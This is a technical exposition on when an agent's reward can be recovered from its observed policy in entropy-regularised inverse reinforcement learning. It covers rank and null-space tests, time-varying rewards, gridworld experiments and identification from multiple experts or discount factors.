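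A chessboard shows why behaviour in a periodic environment is not enough to recover the reward. Suppose the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so that it alternates between white and black squares. Cao and colleagues describe a change of reward that does not affect such an agent's behaviour: add c to the reward on white squares and subtract c/γ from the reward on black ones. If the agent starts on white, the first step brings an extra c and the second brings −c/γ, which discounting turns into −c. These cancel, as does every later pair of steps. If the number of steps is odd, the last one leaves a remainder, but it is the same on every path. An agent rewarded for white squares and penalised for black ones therefore behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to colour, however long the task lasts. If the agent could stand still on even one square, it could choose which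 colour to be on at a given time, and the two agents would behave differently.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse in a maze values should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. This advice assumes that the mouse knows when the trial will end and plans accordingly. In the two-state example, the agent can stay in either state, but its reward still cannot be recovered from its behaviour in an endless task.

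### A rank condition for random transitions

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions, and to tasks that end with a known terminal reward. The argument is simplest when the terminal reward is zero. Write v for the unknown value function V_{T−1} at the last decision, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the policy formula for an earlier time t and solving for V_t gives the recursion

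V_t(s) = λ log(π_{T−1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) + v(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s').

The soft Bellman equation combines all the actions in a state, but this equation holds for each action separately. The observer can therefore choose any sequence of actions a₀, …, a_{T−1} and apply the recursion along it from the starting state. The result is

V_0(s_0) = G(a₀, …, a_{T−1}) + Σ N(s) v(s), summing over states.

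Here G depends only on the observed policy and the transition probabilities, and N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the chosen actions. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so subtracting one sequence's equation from another's gives a linear equation for v with known coefficients.

Two conditions make these equations sufficient:

- The environment has full access at horizon T if the agent can be in any state, with positive probability, when it makes its last decision. Otherwise the observer would not know π_{T−1} everywhere.
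- It has full action rank if the vectors N for all possible action sequences, stacked as the rows of a matrix, have rank n.

The entries of every row add up to 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹, so the equations cannot distinguish v from v plus a constant. If the rank is n, they determine v up to that constant. Cao and colleagues' theorem says that, under full access, the policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the action rank is full. The required rank is n, rather than nm as for Kim and colleagues' matrix, because behaviour at the last decision already shows how the actions within each state compare.

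There are usually far more action sequences than unknowns, so the equations for a given policy may have no solution. In that case, no fixed reward explains the policy, whereas in an endless task there is always a reward that does.

Cao and colleagues also prove that identification is impossible unless the environment has full access at some horizon. This rules out identification in environments with a starting state that the agent can never return to, as well as in periodic ones. Every trajectory passes through that starting state exactly once, so raising all the rewards there by the same amount doesn't affect behaviour.

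Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every other state from its starting state within d steps. If the agent can also stay in its starting state, a horizon of d + 1 decisions is always long enough. If instead the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R' have no common factor greater than 1, d + RR' decisions are enough.

The same bounds hold for random transitions if, in each state, the actions' vectors of transition probabilities have a rank equal to the number of possible next states. Suppose one action leads to states x and y with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and another with probabilities (0.1, 0.9). Nine eighths of the first vector minus one eighth of the second is (1, 0), a certain move to x. The agent cannot take this combination of actions, but the observer can combine the corresponding equations in the same way, and so can treat the environment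 as deterministic. The method fails if every action leads to every state with equal probability, because all the vectors are then identical. Kim and colleagues had left open whether random environments are ever weakly identifiable. The theorem shows that many are, since strong identifiability implies weak identifiability.

### A three-state example

Cao and colleagues illustrate their bound with an example that has three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can move to B or C, from B it can only go to A, and from C only to B. The agent starts in A and does not discount future rewards. The table lists every path it can take with four decisions and with five. The last column gives each path's total reward when the reward is 1 in A and −1 in B and C.

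| Decisions | Path | Visits to A, B, C | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A B A B | 2, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A B A C | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A C B A | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | A B A B A | 3, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A B A C B | 2, 2, 1 | −1 |
| 5 | A C B A B | 2, 2, 1 | −1 |
| 5 | A C B A C | 2, 1, 2 | −1 |

With four decisions, the paths end in B, C and A, so the environment has full access. But two of the three rows are identical, so the rank is only 2. An agent that likes A and dislikes the other states can get a total reward of 0 on every path, and it then behaves exactly like an agent with no preferences.

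With five decisions, the rank is 3 and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The agent that likes A can now visit it three times, so its preference shows in its behaviour. Suppose every state has two actions, but both actions in B lead to the same next state, as do both actions in C. For λ = 1, this agent takes the path A B A B A about 7.4 times as often as any of the other three paths, while an agent with no preferences takes all four equally often.

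The general bounds are sufficient but not tight, so they give higher numbers here. Every state is within one step of A, and A lies on cycles of lengths 2 and 3, so Cao and colleagues' formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions. Kim and colleagues' condition gives 11, because T₀ = 5.

Discounting helps here because it makes later visits count for less, so the order of visits matters. The paths A B A C and A C B A, for example, visit the same states in a different order. With γ = 0.9, four decisions already give rank 3.

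Listing paths by hand works only for tiny problems, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With four actions and 15 decisions, there are more than a billion. Shehab and colleagues criticise the rank condition for this growth and replace it with a null-space test that runs in polynomial time.

### Rewards that change over time

All of this depends on the reward staying the same at every step. If it can change, the observer can choose the values V_0, …, V_{T−1} freely and solve for a reward at each time, as in the endless task. The policy then leaves Tn dimensions of the reward undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by potential shaping, with a potential that can change at each step, even when there are infinitely many states and actions. In the two-state example, an agent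 that likes particular moves until the last decision, when it becomes indifferent, behaves exactly like one that values state 1 throughout.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study the intermediate case of a reward that changes only occasionally. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends an interval backwards while some fixed reward fits the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, with 50 decisions and five changes at random times, the algorithm found every change when it had either the exact policy or eight million sampled trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only 1.1 changes on average. The test scored only the timing of the changes, not the rewards between them. The algorithm would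 also miss changes if the agent's reward changed more often than its behaviour requires, because it assumes the fewest changes and an observer can't confirm that assumption from the policy.

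## How can identifiability be tested by computing a null space?

Cao and colleagues eliminate the value functions from their equations, leaving one equation for every possible sequence of actions. Shehab and colleagues keep the value functions as unknowns, so the number of equations grows only linearly with the number of decisions. They can then test whether the policy determines the reward by computing the null space of a single matrix.

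### One matrix for the whole task

In a task with T decisions, the policy formula at time t reads

λ log π_t = r − EV_t + γPV_{t+1}, with V_T = 0.

Shehab and colleagues stack these equations for t = 0, …, T − 1. They collect the unknowns in one long vector x = (r, V_0, …, V_{T−1}) and the observed log-probabilities in another, Ξ = (λ log π_0, …, λ log π_{T−1}). The system becomes Φx = Ξ, where Φ consists of these blocks:

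| Time | r | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 | … | V_{T−1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | −E | γP | 0 | … | 0 |
| 1 | I | 0 | −E | γP | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| T−1 | I | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | −E |

The identity matrix I appears in every row because the reward is the same at every time. The last row has no γP because nothing follows the last decision. If the task ends with a known terminal reward g, the vector γPg moves to the right-hand side and Φ stays the same.

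The optimal policy is arbitrary in states that the agent cannot reach, so the equations for those states contain no information. Shehab and colleagues call a state accessible at time t if some policy reaches it at that time with positive probability. They delete the rows for all other combinations of state and time. From here on, Φ and Ξ contain only the remaining rows.

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 0 and makes two decisions can be in either state at the second one. Two rows remain for time 0 and four for time 1:

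| Time, pair | r(0,a) | r(1,a) | r(0,b) | r(1,b) | V_0(0) | V_0(1) | V_1(0) | V_1(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, (0,a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0, (0,b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, (0,a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, (1,a) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, (0,b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, (1,b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

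The column for V_0(1) contains only zeros, because the agent never starts in state 1.

### The hidden reward changes

Suppose the rewards r and r + k lead to the same policy, and let w_t be the difference between their value functions at time t. Subtracting one system from the other gives, for every accessible state,

k(s,a) = w_t(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w_{t+1}(s'), with w_T = 0.

The vector (k, w_0, …, w_{T−1}) is therefore in the null space of Φ.

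Conversely, adding the first part, k, of any vector in the null space to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. At the last decision, k(s,a) = w_{T−1}(s), so all the actions in a state gain the same amount. The agent's choice there stays the same, and the value of the state rises by w_{T−1}(s). One step earlier, each Q(s,a) rises by k(s,a) plus the discounted average of w_{T−1}(s'). This sum equals w_{T−2}(s), which is again the same for every action. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first decision.

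Shehab and colleagues take the null space of Φ and keep only the first nm entries of each vector, which removes the value functions. These shortened vectors form a subspace K of reward changes, and the rewards that explain the policy are exactly those in r + K. Φ does not depend on the policy or λ, so an observer can compute K before the agent acts.

K consists of the reward changes whose expected discounted total the agent cannot influence. If we add up the discounted values of k along a trajectory and take the expected value, the terms w_1, w_2, … cancel and leave w_0(s_0), whatever policy the agent follows. Conversely, if k has the same expected discounted total under every policy, then adding k to the reward shifts the agent's objective by a constant and cannot alter its choices.

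For the two-state example with a single decision in state 0, the equations require only that k(0,a) = k(0,b). The two rewards in state 1 can take any values, so K has dimension 3. With two decisions, the last one requires k(0,a) = k(0,b) = w_1(0) and k(1,a) = k(1,b) = w_1(1). At the first decision,

k(0,a) = w_0(0) − 0.9 w_1(0) and k(0,b) = w_0(0) − 0.9 w_1(1).

Since k(0,a) = k(0,b), it follows that w_1(0) = w_1(1), and all four entries of k are equal. K now contains only constants.

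This result depends on the condition V_T = 0. If the observer did not know what follows the last observed decision, V_T would also be unknown. Adding the same function w to V_0, …, V_T would then change the reward by Ew − γPw at every time, so K would contain the whole shaping subspace U. This is why an observer who misses the last decision in the two-state example can identify the reward no better than in the endless task.

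For rewards that may vary over time, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that only potential shaping preserves the policy in every state, including those the agent never visits. They distinguish this from preserving the distribution of trajectories, which also allows any change to state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero. The second condition is the relevant one because an observer has only the trajectories. Without discounting, K consists of the reward changes that preserve this distribution and are the same at every decision.

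### Does any fixed reward fit?

Shehab and colleagues also use the same matrix Φ to test whether any fixed reward explains a time-varying policy, proving that one does exactly when Ξ lies in the image of Φ. In that case the system has a solution (r, V_0, …, V_{T−1}), and substituting it into the soft Bellman equation, as in the endless task, confirms that these V_t are the value functions of r. The observer can check whether Ξ lies in the image by appending it to Φ as a column and seeing whether the rank stays the same.

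With two decisions from state 0, the six rows of Φ in the two-state example are linearly independent. Every right-hand side then has a solution, so every policy that gives all actions positive probability passes the test. With three decisions, Φ has ten rows but only rank 8, and some policies fail. Consider an agent that heads for state 1 with probability 0.711 at the first decision and then chooses at random twice. Because its last choice is random, the two actions in each state must have equal rewards. Because its second choice is also random, the two states must have equal values at the last decision, so all four rewards are equal. But an agent with such a reward would also choose at random at the first decision, so no fixed reward fits this policy.

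The test is much harder to pass in larger tasks. If a task has 25 states, 4 actions and 15 decisions, and every state is accessible at every time, a policy consists of 15 × 25 × 3 = 1,125 independent numbers. A fixed reward supplies at most 99 once we ignore the constant, so most arbitrary policies will fail. A failure shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. The reward may have changed during the task, for example, or the agent may not plan as the model supposes.

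Shehab, Tercan and Ozay use this test in their algorithm to find the times at which a reward changes. For an interval of L decisions, they solve a system with mnL equations and (m + L)n unknowns. A reward that fits an interval also fits every shorter part of it, so they can locate the start of each interval by binary search. If the reward changes k times, the search takes on the order of k log T tests. When they have only sampled trajectories, they replace each equation with a pair of inequalities that allows for estimation error, because even a small error can move Ξ out of the image of Φ.

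### Four degrees of agreement

Two rewards that lead to the same policy may also agree in other ways. Let C be the set of constant vectors. For each starting state s, let M_s be Kim and colleagues' path matrix, which has one row for each feasible path from s, but with discounted visit counts as its entries. Stacking these matrices for all starting states gives M. The vector Mk then lists how much a reward change k adds to the discounted total reward of each path.

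Every row of M sums to 1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}, so adding a constant to the reward changes every path's total by the same amount. If another change k also shifts every total equally, then subtracting a suitable constant from k leaves a vector in the null space of M, written ker M. The changes that shift all path totals equally are therefore the elements of C + ker M, where C is the set of constant vectors.

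Shehab and colleagues use this to define four equivalence relations, each stricter than the one above it in the table. An environment has the property in the last column if any two rewards with the same policy also agree in the way the row describes.

| The two rewards have | Their difference lies in | The environment is |
|---|---|---|
| the same policy | K | – |
| the same path totals, up to a constant for each starting state | C + ker M_s, for every starting state s | weakly identifiable |
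| the same path totals, up to one constant overall | C + ker M | almost-strongly identifiable |
| the same rewards, up to a constant | C | strongly identifiable |

An environment is weakly identifiable if K lies in C + ker M_s for every starting state s, almost-strongly identifiable if K lies in C + ker M, and strongly identifiable if K lies in C. Since C always lies in K, strong identifiability means that K equals C and so has dimension one.

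Almost-strong identifiability, which Shehab and colleagues introduced, differs from weak identifiability only when the agent can start in more than one state. In that case, an observer of a weakly identifiable environment learns how much the agent prefers one path to another from the same starting state, but not whether it prefers one starting state to another.

Small changes to the two-state example produce every level:

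| Decisions | Starting states | Transitions | Dimension of K | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | original | 1 | strong |
| 1 | 0 | original | 3 | almost-strong |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | original | 2 | weak |
| 2 | 0 | every action leads to either state with probability ½ | 2 | none |

In the second row, the observer knows everything about the paths the agent can take and is ignorant only about state 1, which the agent never visits. In the third row, the agent visits both states but never chooses between them.

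The last row is a two-state version of Kim and colleagues' example of a random environment. Here K consists of the vectors (x, y, x, y), which give a reward of x in state 0 and y in state 1. The agent cannot influence where it lands, so the expected total is the same under every policy. The actual total is 1.9x if it lands in state 0 and x + 0.9y if it lands in state 1. An environment fails to be weakly identifiable exactly when K contains a change like this one, whose actual total depends on chance although its expected total is the same under every policy. Kim and colleagues could verify weak identifiability only for deterministic environments, whereas the inclusion applies to any environment.

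### What the tests cost

The strong test has four steps: find the accessible states, build Φ, compute a basis of its null space, and find the dimension of K. Φ has at most Tnm rows and nm + Tn columns. Gaussian elimination takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of columns, so the running time is polynomial in n, m and T. For 25 states, 4 actions and 15 decisions, the matrix is at most 1,500 by 475, and elimination takes a few hundred million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

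Checking the weaker properties directly from their definitions takes more computation, because M has a row for every path. On a grid where each of four actions can lead to five squares, 15 decisions allow up to about 3 × 10¹⁹ paths. To avoid storing this matrix, Shehab and colleagues compute a basis of K and go through the paths one at a time, checking whether each basis vector adds the same amount to every path. A basis is enough, because if two vectors each add the same amount to every path, so does any combination of them. The procedure can stop as soon as a basis vector adds different amounts to two paths, and running it separately for each starting state tests weak identifiability. It saves memory, but confirming that an environment has the property still requires visiting every path.

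A shortcut that their paper does not contain removes this problem. A list of totals is constant exactly when its largest and smallest entries are equal, and backward recursion finds both without listing any paths. For a basis vector k, set H_T = L_T = 0 and compute

H_t(s) = max [k(s,a) + γH_{t+1}(s')] and L_t(s) = min [k(s,a) + γL_{t+1}(s')],

where the maximum and minimum run over all actions a and all next states s' that can follow. The environment is weakly identifiable if H_0(s) = L_0(s) for every basis vector and every starting state s. It is almost-strongly identifiable if, for each basis vector, this common value is also the same for all starting states. In the grid, each recursion takes at most 15 × 100 × 5 = 7,500 steps per basis vector. Both weaker tests therefore run in polynomial time too.

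The value differences w_t in the null space of Φ give an even more direct check. The total of k along a path differs from w_0(s_0) only by the terms from random transitions, which compare w_{t+1} in the state reached with its average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total is constant only if every term is zero. Weak identifiability therefore requires w_{t+1} to take the same value in all the states to which an action may lead.

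An observer can also compute the action rank of Cao and colleagues without listing all the action sequences. Each sequence gives two vectors, the probabilities p of being in each state now and the discounted visits N so far. Another action changes the pair (p, N) by a linear map, so the span of the new pairs depends only on the span of the old ones. At each step, the observer can replace all the pairs with a basis of at most 2n of them, apply the m maps, and reduce the result to a basis again. After the last decision, the remaining N vectors span the same space as those from all the sequences. Full action rank can also be checked in polynomial time this way. The null-space test still has the advantage that it gives the hidden directions and does not require every state to be accessible at the last decision.

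The test is simpler still when every state is accessible at every time, and Shehab and colleagues note that a faster version exists for this case. The last decision forces k to be a function u of the state alone. The decision before it requires the average of u over next states to be the same for all actions. Continuing backwards, we find that K consists of the functions u(s) whose expected value after 1, 2, …, T − 1 steps the agent cannot influence. Each additional decision either shrinks K or leaves it the same, and once a decision leaves it the same, no later one can shrink it. Since there are only n unknowns, K reaches its final size after at most n decisions.

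### Three gridworlds

Shehab and colleagues applied the test to three 5-by-5 grids. The agent can go up, down, left or right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves at random to one of the four neighbouring squares or stays where it is. The agent makes 15 decisions from a single starting square, and the reward may be any function of square and action.

| Grid | Starting square | Strongly identifiable? | Where the hidden changes lie |
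|---|---|---|---|
| Open | any | yes | only the constant |
| Strip that the agent can leave but not enter | inside the strip | no | squares of the strip |
| Wall that allows only upward movement along the left column | bottom left | no | squares of the left column |

The open grid stopped being strongly identifiable when Shehab and colleagues removed self-transitions, so that the agent had to change squares at every step. The agent then alternates between two colours of square, as in the chessboard example. They do not report how large K becomes, but we can find a lower bound. Suppose the agent starts in a corner, and call the squares of that colour white and the rest black. We can choose any number u(s) for each white square s and add it to the reward for every action there. We then subtract γ Σ P(s'|s,a)u(s'), the discounted average of u over the squares an action may lead to, from the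 reward for each action on a black square. Each addition after the first cancels, in expectation, with the subtraction just before it. The last of the 15 decisions falls on a white square, so no subtraction is left over. The total therefore changes only by the value of u at the starting square, which the agent cannot influence, so all these changes lie in K. They contribute 13 dimensions, one for each white square. Adding a constant to every reward on black squares contributes another, because the agent always visits them exactly seven times. K thus has at least 14 dimensions, compared with one in the open grid with self-transitions.

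Self-transitions help only if the agent can influence how likely they are. In the open grid, two actions that succeed from the same square differ only in which neighbour they favour. When all squares are accessible, a hidden function u must therefore be equal on all neighbours of a square, so it has at most one value on white squares and one on black. If the agent stays put with the same small probability whatever it does, the two values can still differ, because it cannot influence its chance of being on white at a given time. The values must be equal if it can make staying put more likely, for instance by pushing against an outer wall. This complication does not arise in deterministic environments, where an agent that can stay put does so by choice.

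In the other two grids, Shehab and colleagues conclude that the rewards along the strip or the left column can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the optimal policy. This conclusion requires each change to add the same amount to the reward for every action in a given square, because an extra reward for only one of several actions with the same effect would make the agent choose it more often. It also requires that the agent cannot influence the expected discounted time it spends in those squares. If the agent could return to the left column at will, for example, its choices would reveal how much it valued the column.

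Moving the start outside the strip would not make the second grid identifiable. The agent could then never enter the strip, so the observer would learn nothing about the rewards inside it, not even how they differ between actions.

### Environments that barely pass

Because the dimension of K is a whole number, it does not show how close an environment is to failing the test. In the two-state example, if action b moves the agent to the other state with probability 0.501 and action a with probability 0.499, then with two decisions from state 0, K contains only constants and the environment is strongly identifiable. But an agent that receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 has log-odds of only 0.9 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.0018 in favour of b at its first decision. It chooses b with probability 0.50045, compared with 0.711 in the original example. An observer would need more than a million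 runs to estimate this probability with a standard error below 0.00045, its difference from one half.

Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constant, so they compare the largest with the second smallest. A very large ratio means small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

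Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provide another matrix, the Hessian of the agent's best achievable score, which contains the second derivatives of that score with respect to the rewards. For a fixed reward without discounting, its null space is K, whatever the true reward is. In a deterministic environment with one starting state, the Hessian equals the covariance matrix of the numbers of visits to the state-action pairs, divided by λ. A reward change is hidden if it adds the same total to every path, and hard to detect if the totals differ only a little. When transitions are random, the Hessian includes only the variation that comes from the agent's choices. In the example with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, if the agent has no preferences and so picks each action half the time, the Hessian's curvature in the direction of a higher reward in state 1 is 250,000 times smaller than in the original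 example.

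## What is gained by observing the agent in other environments or with other discount rates?

An observer who knows an agent's policy in one environment cannot tell its true reward r from any other reward in r + U. The shaping subspace U is the image of E − γP, so it changes when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. If the observer knows the agent's policies for the same reward in two settings, many rewards that fit one policy will not fit the other.

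### Where two subspaces meet

Let P₁ and γ₁ describe the first setting and P₂ and γ₂ the second, with shaping subspaces U₁ and U₂. Researchers usually speak of two experts, but they can also be one agent that the observer watches twice. The two experts must have the same reward, and the observer must know both policies, both discount factors and λ. The first policy narrows the reward down to r + U₁ and the second to r + U₂. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put it, the rewards that explain both policies are those in

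r + (U₁ ∩ U₂).

Constant vectors belong to every shaping subspace, so the intersection has dimension at least one. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the intersection contains only constant vectors.

In the two-state example, the first policy narrows the reward to the line (0, 1, 0, 1) + t × (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9), up to an additive constant. In the swapped environment, the log-odds of heading for state 1 are 0.9 − 1.8t, which differ for every t, so an observer who also sees the agent's policy there can work out t.

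*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same reward features, one of which rules out strictly more rewards than the other. This cannot happen with entropy-regularised agents and unrestricted rewards, because every shaping subspace has dimension n, so one can contain another only if the two are equal. The gain from observing several environments then depends on how they combine.

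### A rank test for two experts

Cao and colleagues call a pair of settings value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s'), for all states s and actions a,

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. The left side is a general element of U₁ and the right side a general element of U₂, so the definition is a statement about their intersection. Their theorem says that if the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward explains both.

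To prove it, write B₁ = E − γ₁P₁ and B₂ = E − γ₂P₂. The policy formula for the first expert is λ log π₁ = r − B₁v₁, and the formula for the second has the same r. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

λ log π₂ − λ log π₁ = B₁v₁ − B₂v₂.

The observer knows the left side, which leaves nm linear equations in the 2n unknown state values. Any two solutions differ by a pair (w₁, w₂) with B₁w₁ = B₂w₂. If only constant functions satisfy this equation, the observer knows v₁ up to a constant, and the policy together with v₁ gives the reward.

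It is hard to check the definition directly, because it refers to all possible functions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, replaces it with the rank of a single matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2n − 1.

The matrix has nm rows and 2n columns, and its null space consists of the pairs (w₁, −w₂) with B₁w₁ = B₂w₂. It always contains a nonzero pair, because B₁ maps a constant function c to the constant vector c(1 − γ₁) and B₂ maps it to c(1 − γ₂), so the constants 1/(1 − γ₁) and 1/(1 − γ₂) give the same vector. The rank is therefore at most 2n − 1. If it equals 2n − 1, the only ambiguity is a constant added to the reward. If it is lower, the null space contains a pair that is not a multiple of this one, and B₁w₁ is then a non-constant reward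 change that affects neither policy.

Rolland and colleagues also show that the rank condition is equivalent to value-distinguishing. Suppose B₁w₁ = B₂w₂ and w₁ is constant. Then B₂w₂ is a constant vector, and because B₂ has full rank, only a constant w₂ can produce it. So if one function is constant, the other is too. Cao and colleagues had proved only that their condition is sufficient, and it follows from the rank argument that it is also necessary.

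For the two-state example and its swapped version, the matrix is

[ 0.1 0 1 −0.9 ; 0 0.1 −0.9 1 ; 1 −0.9 0.1 0 ; −0.9 1 0 0.1 ].

The first two columns add up to the same vector as the last two, so the rank is at most 3. The only combination of the first two columns that matches the first two entries of the third column is 10 times the first minus 9 times the second. Its third entry is 18.1, but the third column has 0.1 there. The first three columns are therefore independent, and the rank is 3 = 2n − 1.

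We can also use the two policies to test the assumption that the reward is the same in both environments. They supply 2n(m − 1) independent numbers, while a reward has only nm − 1 once we ignore the constant. When the rank condition holds, the policies must satisfy nm − 2n + 1 equations if a shared reward exists. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 201 such equations. The two-state example has one, which requires the log-odds of choosing action a, added over the two states, to be the same in both environments. For the agent that values state 1, the sum is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 before the swap and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 after it. If the agent instead chose action a 71% of the time in both states after the swap, the sum would be 1.8, and no single reward would explain both policies.

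The test extends to any number of experts. For three, the matrix is

[ B₁ B₂ 0 ; B₁ 0 B₃ ],

and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when its rank is 3n − 1. Each further expert adds a row of blocks and n columns. With k experts the required rank is kn − 1, and the number of hidden dimensions is kn minus the actual rank.

### Changing only the discount factor

Two experts in the same environment may differ only in how patient they are. Write P_a for the n by n transition matrix of action a. The equation B₁w₁ = B₂w₂ then becomes

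w₁ − w₂ = P_a(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂), for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the function z = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, then z is constant, so w₁ − w₂ is constant, and therefore w₁ and w₂ are too. Conversely, every non-constant z with this property gives a change in reward that cannot be detected from either expert's policy.

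The reward is thus identifiable if and only if the matrix formed by stacking the differences P_{a₁} − P_{a₂}, P_{a₁} − P_{a₃} and so on has rank n − 1. The values of the two discount factors don't matter as long as they differ.

In the two-state example, P_a − P_b = [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ], which has rank 1 = n − 1, so discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough. The behaviour also shows this. An agent with discount factor γ and a reward on the line heads for state 1 with log-odds 0.9t + γ(1 − t). These are 0.9 for every t when γ = 0.9, but 0.5 + 0.4t when γ = 0.5, so the second discount factor lets us determine t.

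| t | Heads for state 1, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.711 | 0.525 | 0.289 |
| 0 (true) | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 0.858 |

An impatient agent that values state 1 makes less effort to get there, because the benefit comes later. An agent that likes particular moves gets its reward at once, so its patience doesn't affect its behaviour. The last column is the same as for the final decision in a task of fixed length, because in both cases only the immediate reward affects the agent's choice.

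Cao and colleagues tested this approach in the simulated environment with 10 states and 5 actions where their optimisation routine had found wrong rewards from a single policy. That policy was computed for a discount factor of 0.95, and they added the policy that is optimal for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25. The routine then consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before, although it fitted the policies slightly less closely. They attribute the remaining error to the optimisation.

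An experimenter can rarely change how patient an agent is, but slowing down the environment has the same effect. Suppose every action fails with probability ε and leaves the agent where it is. The new transition matrix is (1 − ε)P + εE, and

E − γ((1 − ε)P + εE) = (1 − γε)(E − γ'P), with γ' = γ(1 − ε)/(1 − γε).

The factor 1 − γε does not affect the image, so the shaping subspace is that of an agent with discount factor γ' in the original environment. Two agents with the same reward and shaping subspace have the same policy. For example, if actions fail eight times out of nine, an agent with discount factor 0.9 has the same policy as one with the same reward and discount factor 0.5 in the original environment.

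This method, like any comparison between environments, assumes that r(s,a) stays the same when the transition probabilities change. If the agent's reward depends on the next state, r(s,a) may change, and then it doesn't cancel when we subtract one policy formula from the other. Comparing experts who actually have different discount factors in the same environment avoids this problem, though the recovered r(s,a) may not apply in other environments.

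Sometimes two discount factors are too few but three are enough. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions in which both actions lead to the third state with the same probability, which is 0.3 from the first state, 0.2 from the second and 0.5 from the third. The agent cannot influence its chance of being in the third state at the next step, so two discount factors leave one non-constant direction undetermined, and the rank is 4 instead of the required 5. Adding a third discount factor gives a rank of 8, the required 3n − 1.

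The third expert helps because the agent can influence its chance of being in the third state two steps ahead. From the first state, one action makes this chance 34% and the other 32%, because the actions lead to the first two states with different probabilities. In general, experts with three different discount factors leave a direction of the reward undetermined only if it comes from a function of the state whose expected value the agent can't influence either one or two steps ahead. Extra decisions in a task of fixed length narrow down the reward in the same way.

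### When the discount factors are unknown

The rank test requires the observer to know each expert's discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, point out that this is unrealistic in most applications. They give the example of intensive care units, where some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. One can describe this as a difference in discount factor, with the aggressive doctors giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, but medical charts don't record discount factors.

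Yao and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors for two experts, either no reward explains both policies, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one does up to a constant, and it may be false. The two-state example illustrates the second case. Suppose the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer believes they are 0.9 and 0.6. The less patient expert has log-odds of 0.5, so the observer solves 0.6 + 0.3t = 0.5 and gets t = −1/3. The resulting reward reproduces both policies perfectly, and the rank condition holds for the assumed discount factors. But this reward predicts that the agent will head for state 1 about 82% of the time in the swapped environment, when the true figure is 71%.

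More experts make such a coincidence less likely. In experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that a single reward could explain all the policies only for a small set of discount factors. They conclude that in many applications both the discount factors and the reward can be recovered from behaviour. The evidence comes from their test environments, and the result still depends on the assumption that all the experts want the same thing.

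### Random matrices and gridworlds

Rolland and colleagues computed the rank for several simulated environments. They first drew random transition matrices for 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 draws the rank was 35 = 2 × 18 − 1, so two experts were enough. This is expected because a lower rank requires exact relations between the transition probabilities, and random numbers almost never satisfy them. Real environments often have such relations. In a maze, for example, an action can lead only to a few neighbouring squares.

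The second test therefore used a grid of 100 squares. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but with probability α it moved to a random neighbouring square instead. The reward combined a part that depended on the square with a penalty for the action: 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. The rank condition held when one expert had α = 0.4, the other had α = 0.2 and both had a discount factor of 0.9. It also held when the experts had the same α and different discount factors. In both cases, solving the linear equations recovered the reward for every square and action up to a constant.

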